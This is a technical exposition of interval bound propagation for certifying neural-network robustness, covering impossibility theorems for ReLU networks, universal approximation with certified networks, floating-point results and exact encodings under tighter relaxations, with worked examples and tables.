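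Here, multiplying the two matrices fixes the problem, because it gives a single affine layer that computes the same function, and IBP is exact on that layer. Mirman and colleagues asked, in effect, whether functions like 1 − |x| can also be computed by a network on which IBP is exact.

### Three points and every radius below 1

The dataset consists of the points −2, 0 and 2, labeled −, + and −. A network with one output f classifies a point correctly if f has the sign of the point's label.

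Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so at radius 1 the boxes [−3, −1] and [−1, 1] meet at −1, where f would have to be both negative and positive. A classifier can therefore at best have the correct sign on the whole box around each point for every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues call such a classifier completely robust. It is completely provable if IBP also proves the sign at each of these radii.

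Corollary 5.12 in the preprint shows that no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its depth, width or weights, is completely provable on this dataset.

For the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the IBP bounds are loose only around the middle point, 0. On a box around 2 with radius r < 1, the second ReLU is always 0 and the first is linear, so the bounds are exact. The same holds around −2 with the roles reversed. Around 0, both ReLUs are unstable, and the proof fails for r ≥ 1/2.

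The corollary gives a failing radius for each network, not a single radius at which all networks fail. A network's failing radius can be arbitrarily close to 1, because *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) implies that for any fixed radius below 1, there is a network that IBP certifies at that radius.

Small changes to the dataset make the problem solvable. Two points are never enough to cause trouble: with labels − and + at −1 and 1, the network f(x) = x is completely provable. Three points with the labels −, + and − cause trouble only if they are evenly spaced. Suppose the right-hand point moves from 2 to 4. The smallest distance is still 2, so the required radii stay the same, but IBP can now certify the network

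1 − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 1)

at every radius below 1. On [−r, r] the second ReLU is always 0, so only one uncertain term remains and the bound is exact. Even a move from 2 to 2.1 is enough, provided the second ReLU gets a weight of 10. The difficulty therefore arises only when the middle box can grow until it touches a box with the opposite label on both sides.

Extra input coordinates don't remove the difficulty. If the three points lie on one axis of a higher-dimensional space, the box around each point contains the corresponding interval on that axis. IBP bounds on the box are at least as wide as those on the interval, so IBP still can't certify all three points.

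### Why every network fails

Suppose a network f is completely robust on the three points. Then f is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside. A ReLU network is continuous, so f(−1) = f(1) = 0.

The main step is Theorem 5.10 of the preprint. Let N be a non-empty, closed and bounded set of inputs at which a ReLU network has the same output y, and let B be the smallest box that contains N. Then there is a box M strictly inside B for which the IBP output range contains y.

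Here N consists of −1 and 1, the common output is 0, and the smallest box is [−1, 1]. The theorem therefore gives an interval M = [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 whose IBP range contains 0. Let r be the larger of |a| and |b|, so that r < 1 and [−r, r] contains M. Since a larger input box never has a smaller IBP range, the range on [−r, r] also contains 0. IBP therefore cannot prove that f is positive on [−r, r], even though f is positive there.

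In the example network, M can be [−1/2, 1/2], for which the IBP range is [0, 1]. One can find this box by working backwards from the output, which is 1 − p − q, where p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). The inputs 1 and −1 give (p, q) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output is 0 at both points. It is also 0 at their midpoint, (1/2, 1/2), because 1 − p − q is linear in p and q.

No input produces this midpoint, since p or q is always 0. But p equals 1/2 at x = 1/2, and q equals 1/2 at x = −1/2, so IBP allows p = q = 1/2 on any input interval that contains both x values. The smallest such interval is [−1/2, 1/2], which lies strictly inside [−1, 1].

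### The induction behind the theorem

Mirman and colleagues prove the theorem for all ReLU networks by breaking a network into elementary operations, such as copying a value, adding two values or applying a ReLU. Running IBP one operation at a time gives the same bounds as running it layer by layer, so induction over these operations covers every network.

The induction needs a suitable definition of "strictly inside". The usual notion, the interior of a box, fails when a neuron is constant. For example, if a ReLU outputs 0 for all the inputs considered, the box of values in its layer is flat in that coordinate and has no interior at all. The proof therefore uses the relative interior. A box A is a relative subset of a box B if two conditions hold:

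- In each coordinate where B has positive width, A stays strictly between B's endpoints.
- In each coordinate where B is a single value, A is that same value.

Unlike ordinary inclusion, this relation can fail when the outer set is enlarged. For example, {0} is a relative subset of itself but not of [0, 1], because 0 is an endpoint of that interval. The proof therefore has to show at each step that the boxes remain relative subsets.

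The proof uses Lemma 5.9 to carry a box back through the earlier layers. Let X be a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let Y be any box that is a relative subset of the smallest box around the network's true outputs on X. The lemma shows that some relative subset X′ of the smallest box around X has an IBP range that covers Y. IBP therefore needs less than the full input box to cover a Y that excludes the extreme outputs.

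The main cases of the two inductions are as follows:

| Operation | Lemma 5.9: which X′ covers Y | Theorem 5.10: which M has y in its IBP range |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, x → (x, x) | The smallest interval that contains both sides of Y | N itself, since only one input gives a particular pair |
| Addition | Both input intervals, shrunk in proportion until their sum is Y | The centre of the smallest box around N, which has the same sum |
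| ReLU | Y itself if some inputs are positive, otherwise the midpoint of the inputs | N itself if y > 0, otherwise the midpoint, which is also at most 0 |
| One stage after another | Apply the lemma to the second stage, then to the first | Apply the theorem to the second stage, then use the lemma for the first |

The dependency problem arises when the network copies x. The true outputs (x, x) lie on the diagonal of a square, but the IBP bounds include the whole square. In the example, the copies of x have to reach 1/2 and −1/2 separately, and the smallest interval containing both values is [−1/2, 1/2].

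Addition allows points that no input produces to give the output y. If two different pairs have the same sum, their midpoint also has that sum, whether or not any input produces it.

The last row combines the two statements. If f applies h and then g, the theorem for g gives a box strictly inside the smallest box around h(N) whose IBP range under g contains y. The lemma for h then gives a second box, strictly inside the smallest box around N, whose IBP range under h covers the first. The proof doesn't estimate how much smaller M is than [−1, 1], so the failing radius can approach 1.

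### Which functions the theorem rules out

Read literally, the abstract of the journal version describes the main theorem too broadly. Mirman and colleagues present it there as a limit on non-invertible functions, which take the same value at different inputs. But IBP gives exact bounds on every box for some non-invertible functions, including x + y, which is 0 along a whole line, and ReLU, which is 0 at every negative input.

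For a function of one variable, IBP bounds are not exact on every box if the function has the same value y at both ends of an interval and stays strictly above y, or strictly below it, in between. The box M from Theorem 5.10 lies strictly between the ends, so the function never takes the value y on M, but the IBP range contains y. Every continuous function that rises somewhere and falls somewhere else has such an interval around one of its peaks or valleys. A ReLU network for a function of one variable can therefore have exact IBP bounds on every box only if the function is monotone.

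Baader and colleagues, who also study other relaxations, give |x| as an example of a function that no ReLU network can encode with exact IBP bounds. They also prove that every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable has an encoding on which IBP is exact.

### A robust network always exists

Interval bounds cannot fully certify this problem even though robust networks for it exist. By Proposition 5.13 of the preprint, for any finite set of labelled points on a line, some one-hidden-layer ReLU network is completely robust, meaning that its output has the correct sign around each point at every radius below half the smallest distance between points.

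The construction adds up one tent-shaped function per point, positive or negative according to the point's label. Each tent has height 1 at its own point and falls linearly to 0 at distance δ, the smallest distance between any two points. At a distance r < δ/2 from one of the points, that point's tent has height 1 − r/δ. At most one other tent is nonzero there, and its height is at most r/δ, which is smaller, so the sum has the correct sign.

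For the points −2, 0 and 2, the sum of the tents equals 1 − |x| between −2 and 2. The preprint builds each tent from three ReLUs. On the middle box, IBP gives this network a lower bound of 1 − 4r, so it proves robustness there only up to r = 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the two-ReLU network that computes the same function on that box. By Corollary 5.12, there is no network for which IBP proves robustness at every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues call it a paradox that every dataset has a robust classifier while some simple datasets have none that interval analysis can fully prove robust.

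### One hidden layer and many alternating points

The preprint contains a second impossibility result, for a radius fixed in advance. The dataset is a row of points 2 apart with alternating labels. Theorem 4.6 shows that, for any radius 0 < α ≤ 1, IBP cannot certify any one-hidden-layer ReLU network at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Certification therefore becomes impossible at 9 points for α = 0.5 and at 25 for α = 0.1.

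A hidden neuron's slope is the product of its input weight and its output weight. The neuron is active everywhere to the right of its kink if its input weight is positive, and everywhere to the left if the weight is negative. On a box of radius α where the neuron is active throughout, it adds α times the absolute value of its slope to the half-width of the IBP output range. This happens even if other neurons cancel its slope and the true output is constant, because IBP bounds each neuron's contribution separately.

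To go from 1 to −1 over a distance of 2, the output must fall with a slope of at least 1 in size somewhere, and to return to 1 it must rise just as steeply. Each reversal therefore needs new neurons whose slopes add up to at least 2 in size. Neurons facing right stay active at every point further right, and neurons facing left at every point further left. The neurons active at one of the two ends of the row therefore account for at least half of the total slope size. The half-width at that end grows in proportion to the number of points, while the output there is still 1 or −1.

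In a simple design for α = 0.1, the output is constant within 0.1 of each point and changes linearly in between, from 1 to −1 or back, over a distance of 1.8. The slope in between is therefore 10/9 in size. One neuron starts each change and another stops it, so together they add 0.1 × 2 × 10/9 = 2/9 to the half-width of the IBP output range at every later point. The design starts from the middle of the row and uses right-facing neurons for the points on the right and left-facing neurons for those on the left. After four changes of sign in one direction, the half-width is 8/9, and IBP can still prove the sign. After five it is 10/9, and the range contains 0. The design therefore works for a row of 9 points, while Theorem 4.6 rules out every design for a row of 25.

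The proof requires the outputs at the points to be exactly 1 and −1, and the conclusion fails without this condition. For example, consider a network with α = 0.1, the same shape and only right-facing neurons, whose outputs alternate in sign and double in size from point to point (1, −2, 4, −8 and so on). Where the output has size 2ʲ, the half-width of the IBP range is (2ʲ − 1)/3, which is less than a third of the output's size, so IBP certifies this network at radius 0.1 on any number of alternating points.

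Theorem 4.6 limits networks that have to reproduce a given function with values 1 and −1. If the outputs only have to be close to these values, the same argument works with slightly different constants. The theorem therefore does not limit classifiers whose scores may grow without bound, since only the sign of the score matters for the label.

By the classical universal approximation theorem, one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, but this result shows that it is not always enough if the IBP bounds must also be close to the function's true range. Mirman and colleagues mention only the result on non-invertible functions in the abstract of the journal version, not the one-hidden-layer theorem.

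### Other activations and floating-point numbers

According to the preprint, the theorems extend to any monotone and bounded activation, such as the sigmoid, but not to activations that rise and fall. If the activation is the absolute value, one neuron can compute 1 − |x|. IBP then maps [−r, r] to [0, r] in a single step, which gives the exact lower bound, 1 − r, so this network is completely provable on the three points.

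The induction fails for this activation. The inputs −1 and 1 both give |x| = 1, but |x| stays below 1 on any interval strictly between them, so no suitable M exists. In preliminary experiments, Mirman and colleagues found that networks with such activations were no easier to train or certify. They suspect a more general version of the theorem exists.

The impossibility also depends on exact real arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that compute with floating-point numbers, as actual software does. It proves that for any function on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, with its values rounded to floating-point numbers, some floating-point network has IBP bounds equal to the rounded function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the cube. So for any robust floating-point classifier on this domain, there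 is a network that makes the same predictions and that IBP can prove robust.

This holds for ReLU, sigmoid and most other activations used in practice. It even holds for the identity function. A network with identity activations can compute only affine functions over the real numbers, but a floating-point network can compute more because rounding after each addition and multiplication makes even an affine layer slightly nonlinear.

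The two results are compatible because the argument for the three points relies on continuity and on there being infinitely many radii below 1. Over the real numbers, the failing radius can approach 1 along a sequence of networks without reaching it. A floating-point format has a largest number below 1, so a proof at that radius also covers all smaller ones.

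## Networks that approximate any function and can be certified by intervals

For the points −2, 0 and 2, IBP fails on every ReLU network at some radius below 1, but a well-chosen network can bring that radius arbitrarily close to 1. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* proves more generally that for every continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it and has almost exact IBP bounds on every box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most other activation functions and shows that finding such a network is computationally hard.

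### What the theorem guarantees

Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ > 0 be a tolerance. Then there is a single ReLU network such that, on every box inside the set, the IBP lower and upper bounds are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on that box, respectively.

A single point is a box, and on it IBP computes the network's output. The network therefore stays within δ of f at every input, which is the classical universal approximation theorem. The result is new for larger boxes, where IBP can give loose bounds even for a network that matches f perfectly.

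IBP bounds always enclose the network's outputs, but they can miss some values of f because the network only approximates f. The 2019 paper gives the example f(x) = 3x − x³ with δ = 1.6. On [−1, 1], f ranges over [−2, 2], while IBP gives [−2, 1.2] for the constructed network. The upper bound is 0.8 below the maximum of f, which is within the tolerance δ.

For classifiers, the tolerance δ can be small enough to preserve the predictions. Suppose a trained network is robust on a finite set of images, but only a slow complete verifier can certify it. Its smallest margin over the boxes around these images is then positive. For each class, let f be that class's score minus the largest other score, and choose δ below the smallest margin. On each box, f is at least the smallest margin for the correct class and at most minus that margin for every other class. The networks that approximate these functions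 therefore have outputs with the same signs on each box, and IBP can prove this. So for every robust classifier, there is a network that makes the same predictions on these images and that IBP can certify at the same radius. Wang and colleagues state this as a separate theorem.

The theorem also holds for relaxations that are always at least as tight as IBP. According to Baader and colleagues, these include the triangle relaxation, multi-neuron relaxations and the version of DeepPoly that always uses 0 as its lower line.

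### Cutting the function into slices

The proof builds the network explicitly. It limits the looseness of IBP by cutting f into thin horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice is a function of the input that equals 0 where f lies below the slice and δ/2 where f lies above it. Where f lies inside the slice, the function equals the height of f above the slice's lower edge. The slices add up to f minus its overall minimum.

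The network contains one subnetwork per slice. The IBP bounds on each subnetwork's output stay in [0, 1], and the final layer multiplies that output by δ/2, so the IBP error is at most δ/2 per slice. These errors could add up if there are many slices, so the rest of the construction makes IBP exact on all but a few of them.

The next step is to lay a grid over the domain, so fine that f changes by at most δ/2 between any two points whose coordinates all differ by at most one grid step. Such a grid exists because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set is uniformly continuous. For each rectangle with corners on the grid, the construction uses a bump, a small network that outputs 1 on the rectangle and drops to 0 within one grid step outside it. To build the subnetwork for a slice, one adds up the bumps of the grid rectangles on which f lies above the slice and clips the sum at 1:

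1 − ReLU(1 − sum of bumps).

The sum has to include rectangles of every size, not just single grid cells. Suppose f lies above the slice on [0, 3], the grid step is 1 and the input box is [0.5, 2.5]. No single cell contains this box, so the bumps for [0, 1], [1, 2] and [2, 3] each drop to 0 somewhere on it. IBP therefore gives each bump, and their sum, a lower bound of 0, even though at every point at least one bump equals 1. Adding the bump for [0, 3], which equals 1 on the whole box, fixes this. Ordinary approximation doesn't need the larger rectangles because it deals with one point at a time.

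Now take any input box, and let l and u be the minimum and maximum of f on it.

- If a slice lies at least δ/2 below l, f is also above that slice on the smallest grid rectangle around the box. That rectangle's bump is exactly 1 on the box, the other bumps can only add to it, and the clip returns exactly 1.
- If a slice lies at least δ/2 above u, the box is out of reach of every bump in the sum. All of them are exactly 0, and so is the output.
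- If a slice lies well between l and u, its true range on the box is the full range from 0 to δ/2, so the interval [0, 1] loses nothing.

Only the slices near l and u remain. The lower bound can be too low by the slice that contains l and the one directly below it, and the upper bound can be too high by the slice that contains u and the one directly above it. Two slices have a total height of δ, so each bound is off by at most δ.

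### Building a bump

With m inputs, a grid rectangle has 2m sides. The bump has one ramp for each side, which equals 1 on the inner side and falls linearly outside. The bump is the smallest of the 2m ramps, with negative values replaced by 0. The construction computes the smallest of many numbers in a tree of pairwise minima, and each minimum uses four ReLUs:

min(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)].

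This formula repeats x and y, so IBP loses precision. If x is at most d and y can be as large as 1, the true minimum is at most d, but the IBP upper bound can be as high as (1 + d)/2. Each level of the tree can therefore halve the distance between the upper bound and 1.

Steep ramps make up for this loss. Each ramp falls from 1 to 1 − ℓ within one grid step, where ℓ is a power of two between 4m and 8m. This is low enough that the bound is still at most 0 after all the halvings, and the last ReLU sets it to exactly 0. The argument needs one ramp that is low on the entire input box, which always exists because two boxes that don't meet are separated along some coordinate.

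Wang and colleagues count 10m − 3 ReLUs and about log₂ m + 3 layers for a bump. The final clip adds one more layer.

### Other activations

The construction of Wang and colleagues uses the same slices and grid but makes bumps from steps instead of minima. It works for any activation that they call squashable. An activation is squashable if it never decreases and approaches two different finite limits on the left and right, or if a small network of copies of it does so. The sigmoid and tanh satisfy this condition directly. ReLU grows forever, but

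ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x))

is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. The same formula works for softplus, ELU and a smooth version of ReLU. No polynomial activation can work, since networks with polynomial activations don't even satisfy the classical theorem.

The construction uses t, the activation shifted and scaled so that its limits are 0 and 1. For large μ, t(μx) is close to a jump from 0 to 1. In each coordinate, the difference of two such jumps is close to 1 between the sides of the rectangle and close to 0 at least one grid step outside them. The sum of these differences over all m coordinates is about m inside the rectangle and at most about m − 1 at points at least one grid step outside it. One more jump separates the two cases. A bump therefore takes 2m + 1 activations in two layers, or 4m + 2 ReLUs in four layers, because each jump takes two ReLUs.

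For an image with 784 pixels, a bump needs 3,138 ReLUs instead of 7,837. The third layer of activations adds up and clips the bumps, or the fifth and sixth layers do with ReLU. The network's depth is therefore the same for any number of inputs.

The sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so many bumps that should be 0 each contribute a small error. The proof keeps each error below 1/(4G), where G is the number of grid rectangles, so their sum stays below 1/4. It also uses thinner slices, of height δ/3, to leave room for these errors.

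### The clipped step

In one dimension, a simpler version of the construction shows how the positive theorem fits with the impossibility result for three points. It uses the function

φ(x) = β − ReLU(β − (β/(b − a)) · ReLU(x − a)),

which is 0 up to a, rises in a straight line to β at b and stays at β. Baader and colleagues prove that IBP is exact for φ on every interval. The variable x occurs only once in the formula, so there is no dependency problem, and each operation maps the ends of an interval to the exact ends of the next one.

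One hidden layer can compute the same function, but with worse bounds. For a = 0, b = 1 and β = 1, the one-layer formula is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). On the box [4, 6], where the step equals 1, IBP subtracts [3, 5] from [4, 6] and gets [−1, 3]. With φ, the inner ReLU ranges over [4, 6], so the input to the outer ReLU ranges over [−5, −3]. The outer ReLU maps this whole interval to 0, so the bound is exactly 1.

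For the points −2, 0 and 2 with labels −, + and −, choose a small width η and take the network

−1 + (step of height 2 on [−1, −1 + η]) − (step of height 2 on [1 − η, 1]).

The network outputs −1 outside [−1, 1] and 1 between −1 + η and 1 − η. Both steps are constant on intervals centered at −2 or 2 with radius below 1, and on intervals centered at 0 with radius up to 1 − η. IBP returns exactly −1 for the intervals around −2 and 2, and exactly 1 for those around 0.

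For a larger radius r, the box [−r, r] reaches into both slopes. The first step is lowest at x = −r, where it equals 2(1 − r)/η, and the second is highest at x = r, where it equals 2 − 2(1 − r)/η. IBP combines these two values, although they occur at different inputs, and gets the lower bound 4(1 − r)/η − 3. This bound is positive only for r < 1 − 3η/4, while the network is robust for r < 1 − η/2.

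| η | Slope 2/η | IBP gives exactly 1 up to | IBP proves robustness below | Network is robust below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.99 | 0.9925 | 0.995 |

Moving both steps outwards by η/2 centres them on −1 and 1. The network is then robust at every radius below 1, and IBP proves this for every radius below 1 − η/4. A smaller η narrows the gap, but the gap always stays positive, as the impossibility result requires. In this design the slope 2/η grows without limit as the certified radius approaches 1.

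One can also keep the slope at 1 and use more neurons, as in the general construction. The following network computes 1 − |x| between −2 and 2 and equals −1 outside, as a sum of 200 slices of height 0.01:

−1 + Σ ReLU(uₖ(x) − dₖ(x)), for k = 0, …, 199.

Here uₖ is a clipped step of height 0.01 on [−2 + 0.01k, −2 + 0.01(k + 1)], and dₖ is one of the same height on [2 − 0.01(k + 1), 2 − 0.01k]. On [−r, r], at most one slice near the minimum has a loose lower bound, and it is loose by at most 0.01. IBP proves robustness around 0 for every r below 0.995. For the two-ReLU network that computes the same function, 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it could prove this only for r below 0.5. The sliced network uses 1,000 ReLUs instead of two. With slices of height τ, the limit on r is 1 − τ/2, so as τ shrinks, the number of neurons grows without limit but the slope does not.

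### Any number of alternating points

Clipped steps also show that the limit for networks with one hidden layer disappears when a second hidden layer is added. In the earlier row of points, neighbouring points are 2 apart and have opposite labels, and the radius α is fixed below 1. The boxes around neighbouring points therefore have a gap of width 2 − 2α between them. If we place one step of height 2 in each gap and alternately add and subtract the steps, the output switches between −1 and 1.

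On the box around any of the points, every step is constant, so IBP returns exactly −1 or 1. For K points, the network has K − 1 ReLUs in each of its two hidden layers, and its slope is 1/(1 − α) for any K. At α = 0.1 and K = 25, IBP cannot certify any network with one hidden layer that outputs 1 and −1 at the points, but it can certify this network, which has two hidden layers, 48 ReLUs and a slope of 10/9.

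The slope is the same as in the one-layer design that failed beyond 9 points, but a clipped step adds no width to the interval once the box is past the step's sloped part, so the widths don't accumulate.

### Why floating-point networks can be exact

In the floating-point theorem of Hwang and colleagues, the IBP bounds are exact rather than within δ, and the target function does not have to be continuous. Float32, a common 32-bit format, has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, so the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ contains finitely many inputs and boxes, and the network only has to be correct on those.

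The clipped step shows why this removes the error. Over the real numbers, a continuous step needs a rise of positive width η, and some boxes end in the middle of it. No floating-point number lies between two neighbouring ones, so the rise can fit into the gap between them. Just below 1, float32 numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart. If η is 2⁻²⁴, the two-step network for −2, 0 and 2 has an IBP bound of exactly 1 around 0 at every float32 radius below 1. Its slope is then 2²⁵, or about 34 million. IBP still fails on this network at real radii between 1 − 3η/4 and 1, but none of these is a float32 number.

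This calculation assumes exact arithmetic inside the network. Software rounds after every operation, and Hwang and colleagues note that the earlier constructions no longer work with this rounding. For example, the four-ReLU formula for min(x, y) returns 0 instead of y if x = 1 and y is positive but so small that 1 + y and 1 − y both round to 1. The large weights in the earlier constructions can also exceed the largest number the format can represent.

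The first part of their own construction uses rounding errors to map all inputs below a chosen threshold to one number and all other inputs to another. From such thresholds it builds an exact indicator for each box, a function that is nonzero on the box and 0 elsewhere. Adding up the indicators of all boxes inside a set gives an indicator for that set. For a non-negative function, the last part is a weighted sum with one term for each floating-point number z up to the function's maximum, where the term for z indicates the inputs at which the function is at least z. The general case is similar. This resembles the construction from slices and bumps over the real numbers, but with a slice between every two neighbouring floating-point numbers.

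In this theorem, interval operations round to the nearest number, as the network does, so the bounds are exact for the software's outputs. Standard interval arithmetic rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the bounds also hold for the ideal real-valued network.

This theorem covers the common activations if the software rounds them correctly. An activation must be able to output 0 and some number of moderate size, have a threshold that separates lower outputs from higher ones, and not grow too fast. Squashability neither implies these conditions nor follows from them. The identity satisfies them but is not squashable. Conversely, an activation that is constant over the range of finite floating-point numbers and changes only beyond it is squashable. The theorem over the real numbers therefore applies to it, but in software it returns the same output for every finite input.

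### Size and weights

Existence theorems of this kind put no useful limit on the size of the network. Suppose f takes values between 0 and 1 on the cube [0, 1]ᵐ and changes by no more than the largest change in any coordinate. For δ = 0.1, the original construction uses 20 slices and a grid with 20 steps per side. Each coordinate then has 210 possible intervals with grid endpoints, so there are 210ᵐ grid rectangles. The number of ReLUs in the bumps is at most:

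- 29,400 for one input
- about 15 million for two inputs
- more than 10¹⁸²⁰ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image

These figures are upper limits, since a slice uses only the rectangles on which f lies above it. Many of those rectangles are redundant, because the bump for a large rectangle covers every smaller rectangle inside it, but removing them would not change the overall pattern. Ordinary approximation also needs exponentially many neurons for some continuous functions of many variables, so the figures don't show how much of the network's size is due to requiring good IBP bounds. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* leaves open how large the network must be.

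The floating-point construction is no smaller. Even with one input, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ intervals with float32 endpoints between −1 and 1, and the construction may need a separate indicator for most of them.

The weights are also large. In the example, f has a slope of at most 1, but the ramps of the original construction have a slope of 20ℓ, which is 160 for two inputs and 81,920 for 784. With other activations, the required weights depend on how fast the activation approaches its limits, because the error of each bump must stay below 1/(4G). The sigmoid approaches its limits exponentially fast, so μ only has to grow with the logarithm of G. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), is also squashable but approaches its limits so slowly that μ has to grow in proportion to G.

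A certified network can be much smaller if it only has to classify a finite dataset. If the boxes around differently labelled points don't touch, one bump per point is enough, and each class score is the sum of the bumps for that class. On the box around a point, that point's bump is exactly 1 and all bumps for other classes are exactly 0. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this takes about 188 million ReLUs with the bumps of Wang and colleagues. Such a network is easy to write down, but it only memorises the data, and all its scores are 0 on any image away from the training images. Certified networks are large and hard to build when they must also classify new images correctly.

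### How hard it is to find the network

Wang and colleagues study the difficulty of construction through a simpler problem, which they call range approximation. Given a network with inputs in [0, 1]ᵐ and outputs in [0, 1], the task is to find a lower and an upper bound within δ of its true minimum and maximum on the whole cube. This is trivial for δ ≥ 1/2, since 1/2 is always an acceptable answer for both bounds. For every δ < 1/2, they prove that it is both NP-hard and coNP-hard for networks with any squashable activation. Exact verification was already known to be hard, and this result shows that accepting a large error doesn't make the problem easy.

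The proof of NP-hardness turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃". Deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all clauses is a standard NP-complete problem. The network has one input x for each variable X and represents "not X" by 1 − x. It uses steep steps to treat values of at least 0.7 as true and values of at most 0.6 as false, and then to check each clause and whether all clauses hold. An input of 0.5 makes both X and "not X" false, so inputs between 0 and 1 cannot satisfy a formula that no choice of true and false values satisfies.

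The last step makes the network's maximum greater than 1/2 + δ if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1/2 − δ if it is not. Estimating the maximum to within δ is therefore enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could convert any given network into one that computes nearly the same function and has IBP bounds within δ of the true range. Running IBP once on the whole cube would then solve range approximation in polynomial time, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. The same argument applies to any polynomial-time certifier, so a tighter relaxation doesn't make the conversion easy either.

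Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the difficulty of range approximation. If the network runs in polynomial time and its inputs have finite precision, the problem is in the intersection of Σ₂ and Π₂, the classes at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. It is therefore not much harder than the problems in NP and coNP.

The hardness result concerns the time needed to find the network, and the proof gives no lower bound on the network's size. It is also a worst-case result, based on networks that encode difficult formulas. Wang and colleagues conclude that constructing a provably robust network is hard even when starting from a robust one. The proof supports this for approximating a given network on every box. But a classifier only has to keep the right sign on the boxes around its data, and certified training doesn't have to reproduce any given function, so the theorem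 doesn't show that such training must fail.

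## Functions that can be certified exactly, and why the maximum cannot

The approximation theorems allow a small error δ on every box. Baader and colleagues studied the case δ = 0, asking for each relaxation which functions can be computed by some ReLU network with exact bounds on every box. Only piecewise linear functions can qualify, because ReLU networks compute no others. Tighter relaxations give exact bounds for more functions of one variable. For the two-variable function max(x, y), however, no ReLU network has exact bounds on every box, even with the triangle relaxation.

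### One input variable

The results for functions of one variable are as follows:

| Relaxation | Every monotone function? | Every convex function? | Every piecewise linear function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Multi-neuron, whole layer at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that at least one function in the class has no exact encoding. Other functions in the class may have one. For example, the function x is convex, and IBP is exact on it. The results for convex functions also hold for concave ones, because the output can be negated.

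For an increasing function, the exact IBP encoding is a sum of the clipped steps φ from the approximation proofs, one for each linear piece, with each step as high as the function's rise on that piece. IBP adds up the steps' minima even if they occur at different inputs, and does the same with the maxima. The sums are exact here because the minima all occur at the left end of the interval and the maxima all occur at the right end. Some convex functions have no exact IBP encoding. For example, |x| has none because it falls and then rises.

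The DeepPoly results concern two simplified versions of the certifier. One always uses 0 as the lower line of an unstable ReLU, and the other always uses the ReLU's input v. The two are exact for the same functions because ReLU(v) = v + ReLU(−v). The slope-1 version bounds ReLU(−v) below by −v, so its lower bound on v + ReLU(−v) is 0, the same lower line that the slope-0 version uses for ReLU(v). The upper lines also agree. Replacing every ReLU in this way therefore converts an encoding for one version into an encoding for the other.

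### Two encodings of the absolute value

The networks ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and −x + 2ReLU(x) both compute |x|. Its true range on [−1, 1] is [0, 1], and a direct calculation gives these bounds:

| Encoding | IBP | DeepPoly, lower slope 0 | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| −x + 2ReLU(x) | [−1, 3] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |

The two upper lines in the first encoding add up to 1, as in the earlier example 1 − |x|. In the second encoding, −x + 2(x + 1)/2 also equals 1. Both linear relaxations therefore give the exact upper bound for both encodings.

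The encodings differ in their lower bounds. With lower slope 0, DeepPoly bounds each unstable ReLU below by 0. The resulting lower bound is 0 for the first encoding and −x for the second, which falls to −1 at x = 1. The triangle relaxation also includes the inequality ReLU(x) ≥ x, which gives the second encoding another lower bound, −x + 2x = x. Its output must then be at least max(−x, x) = |x|.

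Standard DeepPoly chooses the slope separately for each neuron, which can make the bound inexact. On [−1, 2], the area rule picks slope 1 for ReLU(x) and slope 0 for ReLU(−x). The lower bound for the first encoding is then x + 0, which has a minimum of −1. Using slope 0 for both neurons gives the exact minimum, 0, and so does using slope 1 for both, because x and −x cancel. The "yes" for DeepPoly in the first table therefore doesn't necessarily apply when DeepPoly uses its standard slope rule.

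### One encoding or exponentially many

Any convex piecewise linear function of one variable has encodings with one hidden layer and one ReLU per kink:

h(x) = b + cx + Σ γᵢ ReLU(±(x − xᵢ)).

Here xᵢ is the position of a kink and γᵢ > 0 is the increase in slope there. Each ReLU can open to the right (plus sign) or to the left (minus sign). Since ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, flipping a sign changes only the linear part, and adjusting b and c cancels that change. A function with n linear pieces has n − 1 kinks and therefore 2ⁿ⁻¹ such encodings.

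Theorem 15 of Baader and colleagues shows that the triangle relaxation is exact for all of these functions. Its lower edge for each ReLU is the ReLU itself, so the lower edges add up to the function h. Its upper edge is the chord, the straight line between the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The chords add up to the chord of h, which h never exceeds because it is convex. The relaxation is therefore the exact convex hull of the graph of h, and its bounds are the true minimum and maximum of h.

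DeepPoly with lower slope 0 allows much less freedom in choosing the network. On a small interval around one kink, where every other ReLU is stable, the lower bound is a single straight line. It extends the linear piece from the side where the kink's ReLU is 0 to the other side. If the line rises or stays flat as it crosses the kink in that direction, its minimum is still exact. If it falls, it drops below the convex function and gives too low a minimum. Every ReLU must therefore be 0 on the side of its kink nearer the function's minimum and active on the other side.

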